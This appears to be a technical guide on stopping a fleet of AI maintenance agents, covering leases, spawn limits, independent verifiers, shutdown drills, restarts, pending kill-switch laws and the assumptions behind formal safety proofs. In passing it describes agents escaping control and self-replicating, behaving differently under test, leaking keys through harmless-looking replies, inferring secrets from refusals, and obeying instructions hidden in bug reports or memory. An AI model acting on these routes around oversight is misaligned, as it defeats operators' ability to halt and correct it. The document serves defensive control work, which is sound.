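Both methods also assume that every process follows the protocol. If D crashes before it acknowledges its job, A waits forever. This is safe, but the operator never receives confirmation. A's count could also reach zero while work continues, which is worse. This happens if an agent acknowledges a job it hasn't finished, or passes on work through a channel that nobody counts, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board in July 2026.

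The harness and the message service should therefore do the counting, because the model's report that it has finished is only text. All messages between agents should go through a service that the controller can close, and the network should block other routes. After closing the service, the controller can read any undelivered messages directly from the service's queues. With this setup, the methods are mainly useful for work spread over several services that no single program can inspect.

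Blocking the known routes may not be enough for long. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) argues that agents which learn, share memory and delegate can find other ways to produce the same effect. The original restriction then still operates and routine compliance checks still pass, but the restriction no longer prevents that effect. The paper proposes a research agenda and does not measure how often this happens. The maintenance company therefore has reason to check which version each server is running, as well as whether the *deploy* tool is disabled.

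The launcher also has to refuse every request during a stop, because refusing most of them may not contain the fleet. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) treats agents that start other agents as a branching process, a mathematical model of how populations grow or die out. If each agent makes *b* attempts to start another and the supervisor approves each attempt with probability *p*, each agent starts *bp* others on average. The supervisor contains the population only if *p* is below 1/*b*.

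Suppose each maintenance agent tries four times to start a new agent, and the supervisor refuses 70% of these requests. Each agent then starts an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 new ones, so the population tends to grow even though most requests fail. A single agent's line of descendants has about a 40% chance of never dying out. For 20 such agents, the chance that all 20 lines die out is about 3 in 100,000.

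Agent populations that escape control can grow quickly. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, such populations, with an average of three offspring per agent, reached 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations. That would take less than two hours if each generation took ten minutes.

A fixed limit on the total number of agents ever started contains the growth at any approval rate. A cap on how many run at once is weaker, because each agent that ends makes room for another, but it limits how many the controller has to stop. *EffGen* sets a default of five concurrent sub-agents. The company's cap should cover the whole fleet rather than each agent separately. If each of the 120 agents could have five sub-agents, and each of those could have five more, there would be 600 sub-agents in the first generation and 3,000 in the second.

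### Leases for agents that nobody can reach

An agent that has lost its connection to the controller cannot receive a stop order, but it may still reach the mail server or the customer database. A lease like the one on each group's release permit covers this case because it expires without the controller having to send a message.

Suppose each agent's permission to make calls lasts 30 seconds and the controller renews it every 10 seconds. To stop the fleet, the controller stops renewing. In the worst case, it has just renewed every agent's permission and the services' clocks are one second slow, so the agents can continue for 31 seconds. At 200 calls a minute, the fleet can start about 103 more calls in that time (31 × 200/60).

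This limit applies only after someone has decided to stop the fleet. If it takes five minutes to detect the problem, the agents start 1,000 calls before the countdown begins. Cutting the lease from 30 seconds to 10 would prevent 67 calls in the worst case, while detecting the problem a minute earlier would prevent 200. Shorter leases also make the fleet more vulnerable to network faults. A 15-second fault does no harm when leases last 30 seconds and the controller renews them every 10, but it would cut off all 120 agents if leases lasted 10 seconds.

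The proxy or the service that receives a call should check the lease, because the harness on an unreachable machine may be faulty. If agents could renew their own sub-agents' leases, each agent in a chain might renew the next one's lease just before its own expired. A chain of four agents could then continue for up to two minutes. The controller can prevent this by setting each sub-agent's lease to expire no later than its parent's.

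Reid and colleagues recommend giving agents a limited lifespan. Unlike a lease, this shuts an agent down after a set time even if all its connections work. It is a slower safeguard, because an orphan with an eight-hour lifespan can still make 800 calls at the fleet's usual rate. The NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. This helps for the same reason as a lease, since a key that the controller failed to revoke soon stops working.

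An expired lease, like a refusal, prevents only new calls. Its expiry is also a loss of signal, so it can set off any triggered task that the controller has not yet disabled.

### Grace periods and calls in progress

The controller usually ends the processes through ordinary process managers, which start and stop programs on a machine. A manager normally signals a program to stop, then waits for a grace period so that the program can save its files and close its connections. If the program is still running after that, the manager kills it without letting it finish. The default grace period is 10 seconds in Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and 30 seconds in Kubernetes. It is usually 90 seconds in systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines.

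These defaults suit a web server that answers requests in under a second, but an agent's tool call may take minutes. If a migration batch needs four minutes, all three managers would kill the program partway through. The company should set a grace period longer than the longest finishing step. The supervisors also have to refuse new calls during this period, because the 20 agents in group 3 could otherwise start about 17 more calls in 30 seconds. The grace period still needs an upper limit, since a program can ignore the request to end.

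Killing an agent's process may leave the programs it launched running. On Linux, a program whose parent has ended gets a new parent and keeps running. The company can avoid this by placing each agent and all its programs in one container or control group, a Linux feature for managing several processes together. The controller can then end the whole group at once, although this does not stop jobs on other machines.

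Killing a process also doesn't cancel the calls it has made to other services. If an average call takes 15 seconds, about 50 are in progress across the fleet at any moment. Khan found in his tests of agent frameworks that cancellation doesn't always work, so the controller should query each service for the outcome of each call. If each request carries a unique number, the service can look up whether it completed or cancelled that call. The controller should list any call whose outcome is unclear as possibly completed, and a person should check it before anyone repeats the work another way.

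### The independent verifier

After the last process has ended, a separate program, which Lu calls an independent verifier, should check whether the stop was complete. If the stop controller missed a sub-agent because its list is incomplete, checking the same list will not reveal the mistake. Lu therefore wants the verifier's criteria and records to be out of reach of both the agents and the software that carried out the stop.

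The verifier can be fairly simple. It doesn't need to understand a billing error to find out whether a process is running. For group 3, it could make these checks:

| What should have ended | Where the verifier looks |
|---|---|
| Agents and the programs they launched | Process lists on every machine the group could use |
| Sub-agents | The launcher's list and the model service's log of requests since the stop |
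| Scheduled and queued jobs | The deployment service, the mail server and the message queues |
| Access | Each service's response to an attempt to use the old keys |
| The faulty rollout | The version installed on each of the 40 billing servers |

The model service's log is especially useful because even a sub-agent missing from every list would have to send requests to the model. The verifier should also repeat its checks after 14:30, when the second batch was due, in case a hidden copy of the schedule survived.

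Lu would have the verifier record its evidence and any questions it could not settle. A successful check covers only the conditions on the list. If the verifier finds something still running, the company should widen the scope of the stop. If the danger is urgent, Lu would stop first and verify afterwards. Lu's proposals concern test environments, where the operator can usually inspect every machine. A company with live customers depends more on outside services, some of which may not report which jobs they still hold.

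### What no stop can reach

Some effects are out of reach of any verifier or stop controller, including what an agent has already done in other organisations' systems. Suppose a maintenance agent has ordered new servers from a supplier. By the time the company revokes the agent's key, the supplier may have shipped the servers and hired its own subcontractors.

Preparation can help in such cases. Reid and colleagues recommend a clearance period before a transaction between agents becomes final, so that people on either side can withdraw. They also want organisations sharing an environment to agree in advance on how they will jointly respond to a data leak. The NCSC encourages operators to make their agents' activity easy to attribute, for instance by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. Another company could then see whose agent was causing trouble, block it and contact the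 operator.

A copy of an agent outside the company's control is harder to deal with. *Reachability, Not Observation* cites a 2024 demonstration by Pan and colleagues that AI systems could replicate themselves. If an agent copied its harness and instructions to a rented machine and downloaded an open-weight model, it would no longer need the company's model service. The company could still revoke its own keys and let its leases expire, but this would protect only the company's systems. Reid and colleagues point out that in open networks, no central body has the authority to enforce a shutdown across different operators.

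Once a copy is running elsewhere, the company has to find out who operates the machine and ask them to switch it off. The main defence is therefore to stop copies from leaving, using the same network restrictions that make an emergency stop possible. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, warned after the incidents of summer 2026 that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

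## Testing the stop, restarting and meeting legal requirements

Few organisations know whether they could stop their agents, because few have tried. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The maintenance company should not consider its stop mechanism finished until it has passed a series of drills, within limits the company set before the first drill.

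### The stand-down drill

In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost their access and stopped all activity. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that agents pass a drill before they get access to any systems, and that the drill be run on agents working as a team. Drilling OpenAI's agents one at a time would not have revealed what they could do together through their message board.

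In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for a broadband provider. An employee asks an agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and an unsent notice to a supplier. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Tsipursky does not accept a green dashboard as evidence, so someone then independently checks whether the queued actions and sub-tasks stopped, whether the agent's keys still work, and whether the logs recorded what happened.

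The maintenance company could start with a copy of its billing system that contains invented customers. Suppose all 20 agents in group 3 are working there when an engineer orders the group to stop at 10:00:00. At 10:00:20 the dashboard shows them all as stopped. The independent verifier then takes four measurements:

| Measure | Where the verifier looks | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to last action, not counting listed finishing steps | The logs of the services that received the calls | 31 seconds | 48 seconds, when the mail server accepted a message |
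| Orphans | Process lists, the launcher's list and the model service's log | 0 | 1 sub-agent |
| Work left inconsistent | The billing records and the version on each server | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent agents stopped | Failed calls by agents outside group 3 | 0 | 2 agents in group 4 |

The drill fails even though the dashboard is green, but the results help the engineers find the faults. A lease should let an agent continue for at most 31 seconds, so the mail server is probably not checking leases. The two agents in group 4 may have shared a key with group 3.

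A stop that works on a quiet morning may still fail in worse circumstances, so the engineers should create some of these on purpose:

| Condition | How to create it | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-transaction | Order the stop halfway through a migration batch | Records in two different structures |
| Network cut | Disconnect ten agents from the stop controller but not from the mail server | A service that accepts calls after a lease has expired |
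| Supervisor down | Crash the group supervisor just before the order | A harness that executes calls when it gets no answer |
| Sub-agents starting | Have several agents request sub-agents as the order goes out | A launcher that accepts late requests |
| Many agents at once | Stop all 120 | Stop orders that wait in a queue |
| Model service gone | Cut the link to the model without warning | Half-finished work that only the model could complete |

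An emergency may involve several of the six conditions at once. They can combine in 64 ways, but testing each one alone and each pair takes only 21 drills.

One safeguard can also hide a fault in another. If the model stops as soon as it receives the order, nobody learns that its key still works when it shouldn't. The engineers should therefore switch off one safeguard at a time and check whether the others are enough to stop the model. In some drills, they should replace the model with a script that ignores the order, keeps calling tools and tries to start sub-agents.

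People and other AI systems can look for further weaknesses. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends such testing before an organisation deploys its controls. The agencies advise using AI systems as testers only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. "Super intelligence" here means AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told federal agencies to use the term.

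### How many clean drills are enough

Suppose the stop fails with probability *p* in each drill, and the result of one drill does not affect the next. The chance of *n* clean drills in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, the chance of 300 clean drills would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean drills, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For other numbers of drills, the limit comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

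*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean drills support a failure rate of about 10%, and it takes 3,000 to support 0.1%.

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If the company stops part of its fleet every week, that rate means a 41% chance of at least one failed stop in a year.

One failure in 300 drills would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To support a limit of 1% with one failure, the company would need 473 drills in total. If it repairs the fault, the earlier drills tested a mechanism that no longer exists, so strictly speaking the count should start again from zero.

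Tests also have to be independent to count separately. Stopping 20 agents in each of 15 drills gives 300 stopped agents, but they all depend on the same stop controller, launcher and network. A fault in any of these could affect all 20 agents in a drill at once, so the company should count only 15 tests, which can support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 18%.

The 1% limit also doesn't apply to each condition separately. If the company runs 50 clean drills under each of the six conditions, it can claim only that the failure rate for any one of them, such as a network cut, is at most 6%. The overall 1% limit holds only if the conditions occur in the same proportions in real emergencies as in the drills.

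If each drill takes 20 minutes including the clean-up, 300 drills take 100 hours. The company can automate most of them and run them overnight on the copy of the billing system.

### Why drills on agents are weaker evidence than drills on a relay

A relay is an electrical switch that can cut the power to a machine. If it opens in 300 tests under the load it will carry in use, an engineer has good reason to expect it to open in an emergency. The same number of successful shutdown drills on AI agents justifies less confidence.

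Most drills test the stop while agents are doing ordinary work, rather than behaving in the way that would prompt a real emergency stop. In an emergency, the agents may be using a route out of the system that nobody knew about, which engineers cannot rehearse for.

A drill that begins with the stop order also doesn't measure how long it takes to notice the problem. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The maintenance fleet makes 12,000 calls in an hour. In some drills, the engineers should therefore plant a fault and start timing when it appears.

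Suppliers also replace their models. If the company runs one drill a day and gets a new model every three months, each model goes through about 90 drills, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 3.3%. Lu would recheck a control whenever the relevant configuration changes. That happens often in this fleet because the agents deploy new versions of the services around them.

A capable agent may also recognise a test and change its behaviour, as Lu warns. It might stop promptly when the customers are obviously invented but not when they are real. The company can reduce this problem by holding unannounced drills on the live fleet, at irregular times and in the middle of ordinary jobs, because the agents see something much like a real stop. These drills interrupt work, so the company cannot hold hundreds of them, but it can record the same measurements whenever it stops agents for maintenance.

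The evidence is stronger for the parts of the stop that do not depend on the model's cooperation. Ordinary software revokes keys, for example, and drills with the disobedient script test this without any model. Those results remain valid after the supplier replaces the model, unless the new model finds a way around the controls.

### Restarting the agents

Restarting too soon can undo a successful stop. OpenAI, for example, had resumed its tests only four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

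The company should first preserve the evidence, because it may not be able to reproduce the incident. AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, a problem raised at a NIST workshop in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Before cleanup begins, the company should copy the transcripts, tool results, settings, service logs and the agents' saved memory. It does not have a copy of the model, so it should record the exact version and ask the supplier to keep that version.

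Lu also requires someone to check the configuration and review any saved state that the restarted agents will use. Suppose a hidden instruction led an agent to write "billing releases need no approval on Fridays" in a memory file that group 3 shares. Every restarted agent would read that note. A reviewer would probably catch this one but might miss a subtler one. If the company knows when the agent read the instruction, it can restore the memory from a copy made before then. If not, starting with an empty memory is safer, though the agents lose some useful notes. Someone also has to remove the bug report that contained the instruction.

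Each agent then needs new keys, since it may have copied the old ones or passed them on. The company can leave the old keys revoked and set an alarm for any attempt to use them, which would suggest that something was still running after the stop.

The joint US guidance also advises operators to confirm that monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Another stand-down drill on the maintenance company's first few agents would test most of these together.

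The agents should return in small groups, at first with only the *read* and *test* tools. The rule of three can help the company decide how long each stage should last. If the original fault would recur about once in 1,000 calls after a failed repair, the company needs about 3,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Two agents together make 200 calls an hour, so the stage takes 15 hours. The calls must resemble the ones that caused the trouble, so if the fault involved *deploy*, the count starts only once the agents have that tool back. Some faults appear only when many agents interact, so the company has to keep watching closely as it goes from two agents to five, then to 20.

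Finally, the company needs to name who may authorise a restart. The joint guidance recommends resuming only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the guidance also calls for a structured risk assessment first. The engineer on duty could restart a single agent that edited the wrong file, since the full process would be excessive. If customer data has left the company or agents have interfered with a stop, a named executive, or a deputy in their absence, should decide, rather than the manager whose release is late.

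### Laws, bills and guidance in December 2026

None of the following measures yet obliged the maintenance company to have a working stop mechanism in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Effect on the maintenance company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but the duty starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Applies only if its agents count as high-risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Bill in a House committee | No direct duty, but its supplier might have to cut off the model |
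| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Separate bills in the Senate and House | No direct duty unless it sells advanced models |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Bill in the House | Would lead to federal guidelines on controlling agents |
| California executive order | Asks experts for recommendations | None yet |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Published on 16 October 2026 | Voluntary |

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use. Among other things, the overseer must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act does not define that state, so providers must define it for each activity. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that decides school admissions probably would be high-risk, while one that repairs billing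 software probably would not. The earlier start date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as education, and the later one applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is the most detailed of the US bills. The Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction would count as one even if it did no damage. The department could then order measures proportionate to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, and the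 department would verify compliance by audit or inspection. An appeal to the department would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies only to companies that offer these systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Its list of required capabilities does not mention jobs that an agent has already handed to other services. A supplier could therefore cut off the maintenance company's model as ordered, and the deployment service could still install the faulty version at 14:30.

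The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test using an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill's definition of red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, requires a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue about whether escaped agents are still under test. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

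Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models for sale in the United States, but would let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent on 16 September and that Senator Rand Paul objected. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

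The Stop Rogue AI Act, which reached the House on 15 September, is closer to the maintenance company's problems. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them, monitor their actions and decide which uses to accept. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which proposals could make it into a final law.

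In an executive order, California Governor Gavin Newsom asks experts for recommendations that include emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* cautions that the order does not establish that a reliable, universal shutoff exists.

The joint US guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so it covers the testing incidents that Lieu's bill leaves out, but its practices are voluntary. It recommends shutdown policies for cases such as a monitor failing or showing signs of tampering. It defines a control incident as agents taking significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take. If an agent in group 3 obeyed a hidden instruction in a bug report, that would not count as a control incident, but the company would have to stop the agent in the same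 way. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving the victims of control incidents exposed.

### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters of the bills argue that people must be able to switch off a system that escapes control. Congressman Ted Lieu's office warns that powerful AI systems can resist human intervention, and calls for clear federal authority to shut them down. Moran, who wants AI to keep advancing, considers this control part of good stewardship. Kennedy fears that a model able to improve itself could get beyond human control. He rejected Paul's proposal for a study committee because it could delay action.

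Some critics doubt that a kill switch is feasible. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, on laptops and in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares the idea to shutting down the internet globally. These are strong arguments against a universal switch, but Lieu's bill would only require each large provider to be able to stop its own system. That seems achievable for a model on the provider's servers, though it would do little about copies of open-weight models on other people's machines.

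The worry about disruption is harder to answer. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a shutdown could break businesses' workflows overnight, especially if someone orders it too readily or without clear standards. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt the doctors, but their software might depend on a model that the bill covers. The bill does tell the department to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. An ordinary outage could cause the same disruption, so businesses that rely on a model need a fallback anyway.

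Barlet also thinks that clear rules could make organisations more willing to invest in AI. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects a kill switch to let customers rely on controls they can verify instead of on a supplier's assurances. Lieu's bill would only partly achieve this. It requires an audit after an emergency order but no drill beforehand, so a supplier might not discover until an emergency that its switch doesn't work.

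Operators also have to use a working switch in time. When the security company CrowdStrike launched a kill switch for agents inside organisations, Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time" (*CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*).

The bills also differ on who should decide on a shutdown. Kennedy's would leave the decision to the developers, while Lieu's would let the government order one. IT Brew raises the same question about a supplier and its customer. Unlike the supplier or the government, the maintenance company's engineers know that group 3 is halfway through a migration. An outside order should therefore give operators a few minutes' warning, where the danger allows, so they can bring their own agents to a safe state first.

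## Where the guarantees fail

The proofs behind the supervisor and the shield cover even sequences of calls that nobody has imagined, whereas drills test a stop only in situations someone thought to create. But each proof is about a simplified model of the system, and it applies to the company's real servers only if certain assumptions hold.

### From the model to the running system

Gu and Zhu state these conditions in a theorem about two systems. One is the running system, with all its files, keys, messages and database records, which has too many states to list. The other is the Petri net, whose marks record a few facts, such as unspent approvals and whether a freeze is in force. If the supervisor keeps the net out of its forbidden states, no unauthorised action ever takes place in the running system, provided that four assumptions hold:

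1. **Correct start.** The net's first marks describe the system as it really is.
2. **Faithful tracking.** Whenever an action or an outside event changes the system, the harness makes the matching change in the net. Steps inside the agent, such as drafting text, leave the recorded facts true.
3. **Complete list of hazards.** Whenever the net is outside its forbidden states, the running system is safe.
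4. **Complete mediation.** Every consequential action has to pass the harness's checks, and every outside event reaches the harness from a source it can authenticate.

The proof is by induction on the agent's steps. The record is correct at the start, by the first assumption. Suppose it is correct after some number of steps. By the fourth assumption, the next step is a permitted action, a reported event or a step inside the agent, and by the second, the record stays correct after any of these. The supervisor has kept the net out of its forbidden states, so by the third assumption the system is safe. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The proof doesn't use any property of the language model, so it holds for any model.

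Gu and Zhu show that the theorem needs every assumption by describing what could happen without each one. They split the fourth assumption into actions and events.

| Assumption | A failure without it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct start | The net begins with an approval that no person gave, and the agent uses it to deploy | The modeller's judgement |
| Faithful tracking | The harness mistakes a call that deletes the live database for one that deletes the test copy | Engineering, above all the code that matches calls to actions |
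| Complete list of hazards | Nobody listed a leaked key as a forbidden state, so the supervisor permits the calls that leak it | The modeller's judgement |
| Mediation of actions | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line | Engineering: a closed environment, and a trusted program that holds the keys |
| Mediation of events | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the harness, which then permits a release | Engineering in part, and prompt reports from outside sources |

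In all five cases, the harness's records would look normal. The company could discover the first, second and fourth by comparing those records with the ones kept by the reviewers and services, but only after the harm had occurred.

According to Gu and Zhu, the code that matches calls to actions is the part most likely to contain errors. For example, the name "billing" might refer to the test database on one machine and the live one on another. Engineers can test thousands of calls, but not every possible combination of details.

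Faithful tracking also requires an action to take effect together with its entry in the net, with no outside event in between. Suppose the harness checks the incident system at 14:00:00.0 and finds no freeze in force. An incident starts a freeze at 14:00:00.2, and the release goes live during the freeze, at 14:00:00.5. The company can prevent this by having the deployment service check for a freeze in the same operation that makes the release live.

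Some outside events are easy to capture. Tool results already return through the harness, and the company can arrange for human approvals to take effect only through it. But another system has to report an incident or the end of a rollout. If a report contradicts the net, the harness stops permitting calls and alerts a person. A missing report can't trigger this halt, and neither can a late incident report, because the net allows an incident at any time. Gu and Zhu therefore suggest that the harness query the source of a freeze before it permits a release.

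The modeller assumes that the harness's initial marks match the reviewers' actual approvals and that the list of hazards is complete. A person can check the marks against the approvals before the harness starts, but there is no comparable check for the list, because the only evidence of a missing hazard may be the accident it causes.

### Two transcripts with the same recorded facts

Baheri and Wei's certificate depends on the Markov assumption that nothing in a transcript beyond the recorded facts affects what a call does. If two transcripts agree on those facts, the same call must have the same chance of leading to each possible next state after either one.

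This can easily fail. Say the shield for a release agent records only whether the version has an approval, whether its tests have passed and whether there is a freeze. Two transcripts may agree on all three facts although, in one of them, the agent made a last edit after the tests. Suppose 1% of deployments cause harm when the tests are fresh, and 9% when an edit followed them. If the tests were fresh in 90% of the logged deployments, the estimated risk is

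0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8%.

In the earlier example, the margin of error with 4,000 samples is 2.8 percentage points, so the certified risk is 4.6%. A company that accepts a risk of 5% would deploy the agent. The company later switches to a new model that always makes a last edit, and the true risk is then 9%.

The certificate was meant to remain valid after a change of model, but it doesn't here because the estimate depended on a pattern in the old model's behavior that the shield did not record. Recording whether anyone has edited the code since the last test would fix the problem, but an engineer has to realize that the shield needs this information.

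In their Experiment 4, Baheri and Wei used a statistical test to look for facts missing from the state. If the current state records everything relevant, the previous state should not help to predict the next one. They tested this for each combination of state and action with enough data. None of the 160 combinations in their grid simulation failed, nor did any of the 15 in the simulated file system. After they deleted the predicate that recorded whether the agent had confirmation for its change, 4 of the 7 testable combinations failed.

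The test can therefore catch a real omission, but passing it doesn't prove that nothing was omitted. It covers only combinations that occur often in the logs, and the logs of a well-behaved agent may contain few dangerous ones. It also checks only one step back. In the earlier example of a fraud made up of five transfers to one destination, the states just before the third and fifth transfers may look the same, so the test could miss the pattern.

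Using more of the history requires more data. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, no combination in the grid still had enough data to test. In the file system without the confirmation predicate, failures fell from 4 to 2, although the measured differences were larger. They also advise using separate logs to choose the predicates and to calculate the certificate. A company that adds a predicate after a failed test should therefore certify the new shield with fresh logs.

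If the assumption is only slightly wrong, the company can add a surcharge to the certified risk. Let η be the most that the unrecorded history can change the probabilities of the next state, adding up the changes over all possible next states. For a task of at most *T* steps, the surcharge is at most

½ × *T* × η.

In the deployment example, the chances of harm and of no harm each differ by 8 percentage points between the two histories, so η is 0.16. For a single step, this adds 8 points to the certified risk, raising it to 12.6%, which covers the true 9%. Over ten steps it would add 80 points, and the certificate would be almost useless.

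To keep the surcharge within one point over ten steps, η must be at most 0.002. The largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured in the intact file system was 0.08, which would add 40 points. That difference may be due to chance, since shuffling the data often produced differences of up to 0.20, but data this noisy could not confirm an η of 0.002 either. The company can therefore use the surcharge to see how much a missing fact could matter, but it would usually have to guess η.

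### Harm from permitted calls

Even when every assumption holds, a permitted call can carry malicious content, such as a recipient that an attacker chose. The harness's validator checks the details of each call, but Gu and Zhu do not prove that it can detect such content.

A strict validator helps, but some harm can still get through. Suppose the company lets its agents send customers only eight standard replies. Each choice of reply conveys three bits, so an agent under an attacker's control could send a 128-bit key to an accomplice in 43 replies. At 100 calls an hour, this takes 26 minutes, and every reply is harmless on its own. Limiting the number of replies would slow the leak. Keeping keys away from the agents would protect the keys, but not data the agents must read for their work, such as a customer's address.

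Refusals can also leak information. Gu and Zhu cite research in which a hidden instruction makes an agent try a protected action, draw a conclusion from the refusal and pass it on through a permitted call. For example, an agent might try to promote a release while the company has an unannounced billing incident. The refusal suggests that there is a freeze, and the agent then reveals the incident to a stranger in an ordinary-looking message. The supervisor correctly refuses the first call but has no rule against the second. Giving the same error message for every refusal would make such conclusions less certain.

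Several agents can also cause harm together when no single agent's records show anything wrong. Suppose an agent in group 3 changes the billing software so that its error log includes the full customer record, which helps with repairs. At that point, only employees can read the log. The same afternoon, an agent in group 5 gives an outside supplier access to all error logs, which contained no customer data before that day. Reviewers approve both changes, and both pass their tests. Together the changes disclose customer records to the supplier, but each agent's recorded state shows only an approved and tested change.

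Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents may acquire capabilities that none of them has alone and that nobody approved. For the log, the company could add a fleet-level fact, such as "error logs contain customer data", and have the fleet supervisor check it before anyone gets access. But engineers have to notice the connection first. If the fleet makes 50 kinds of change, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to consider, and the order of the changes may matter too.

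Harms that simply add up across agents are easier to prevent. Ten requests a second to a supplier is reasonable for one agent, but if 120 agents each send that many, the supplier receives 1,200 a second. A rate limit shared by the whole fleet prevents this, because the harness can count requests without interpreting them.

### Adding up the risk of 120 agents

A limit on each agent's risk can leave a high risk for the fleet. Suppose the company certifies that each agent has at most a 1% chance of doing irreversible harm during a task, and that each of the 120 agents carries out one task. If every agent's risk is exactly 1% and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

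1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%.

The average number of failures is 1.2. The true figures may be much lower, because certificates tend to overestimate risk, as in Baheri and Wei's grid experiment, but the company can promise only what it has certified.

To keep the chance of any failure in the fleet below 1%, each agent's risk must be at most about 0.008%, which is 1% divided by the 120 agents. This holds even if the failures are not independent, because the chance that at least one agent fails is never greater than the sum of the individual chances.

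Certifying such a small risk from logs is hardly feasible. By the formula used earlier, a margin of 0.008 percentage points would take about 460 million samples for each combination of state and action, even if the logs contained no harm. By the rule of three, 36,000 tasks in a row without harm would support the same limit, and a fleet that completes 1,000 tasks a day could do that in 36 days. But that evidence applies only to the model that did those tasks, under similar conditions, and not to a new model or one that an attacker has taken over. The company would do better to make most harmful calls impossible or reversible, so that it has to certify such small risks for only a few.

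Independence is also a poor assumption for agents that run on the same model. If one agent misreads an ambiguous bug report, the others would probably misread it too. Without a shield, the largest model Baheri and Wei tested usually followed the hidden instruction. If all 120 maintenance agents read such an instruction and followed it at the same rate, about 95 would attempt the harmful action.

The following table compares three fleets in which every agent has a 1% risk of failing. In the second, a common cause makes all 120 agents fail together 0.5% of the time, and the rest of each agent's risk is independent. In the third, the agents only fail together.

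| | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 70% | 46% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures at once | Less than 1 in 2 million | 0.5% | 1% |

Sharing a model may therefore make failures less frequent, but it makes a large failure far more likely. A company with enough staff to repair the damage from two agents at a time would usually cope with the first fleet. With the third fleet, it would go longer without trouble, then face 120 failures at once. Running the groups on different models would reduce this danger, though all the agents could still read the same misleading bug report.

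### Agents that learn from being interrupted

Gu and Zhu's safety theorem covers any response to a refusal, whether the agent gives up, repeats the call or looks for another route. But if the agent finds a route around the harness, the theorem's assumption of complete mediation no longer holds. It therefore matters whether training teaches agents to avoid refusals and interruptions.

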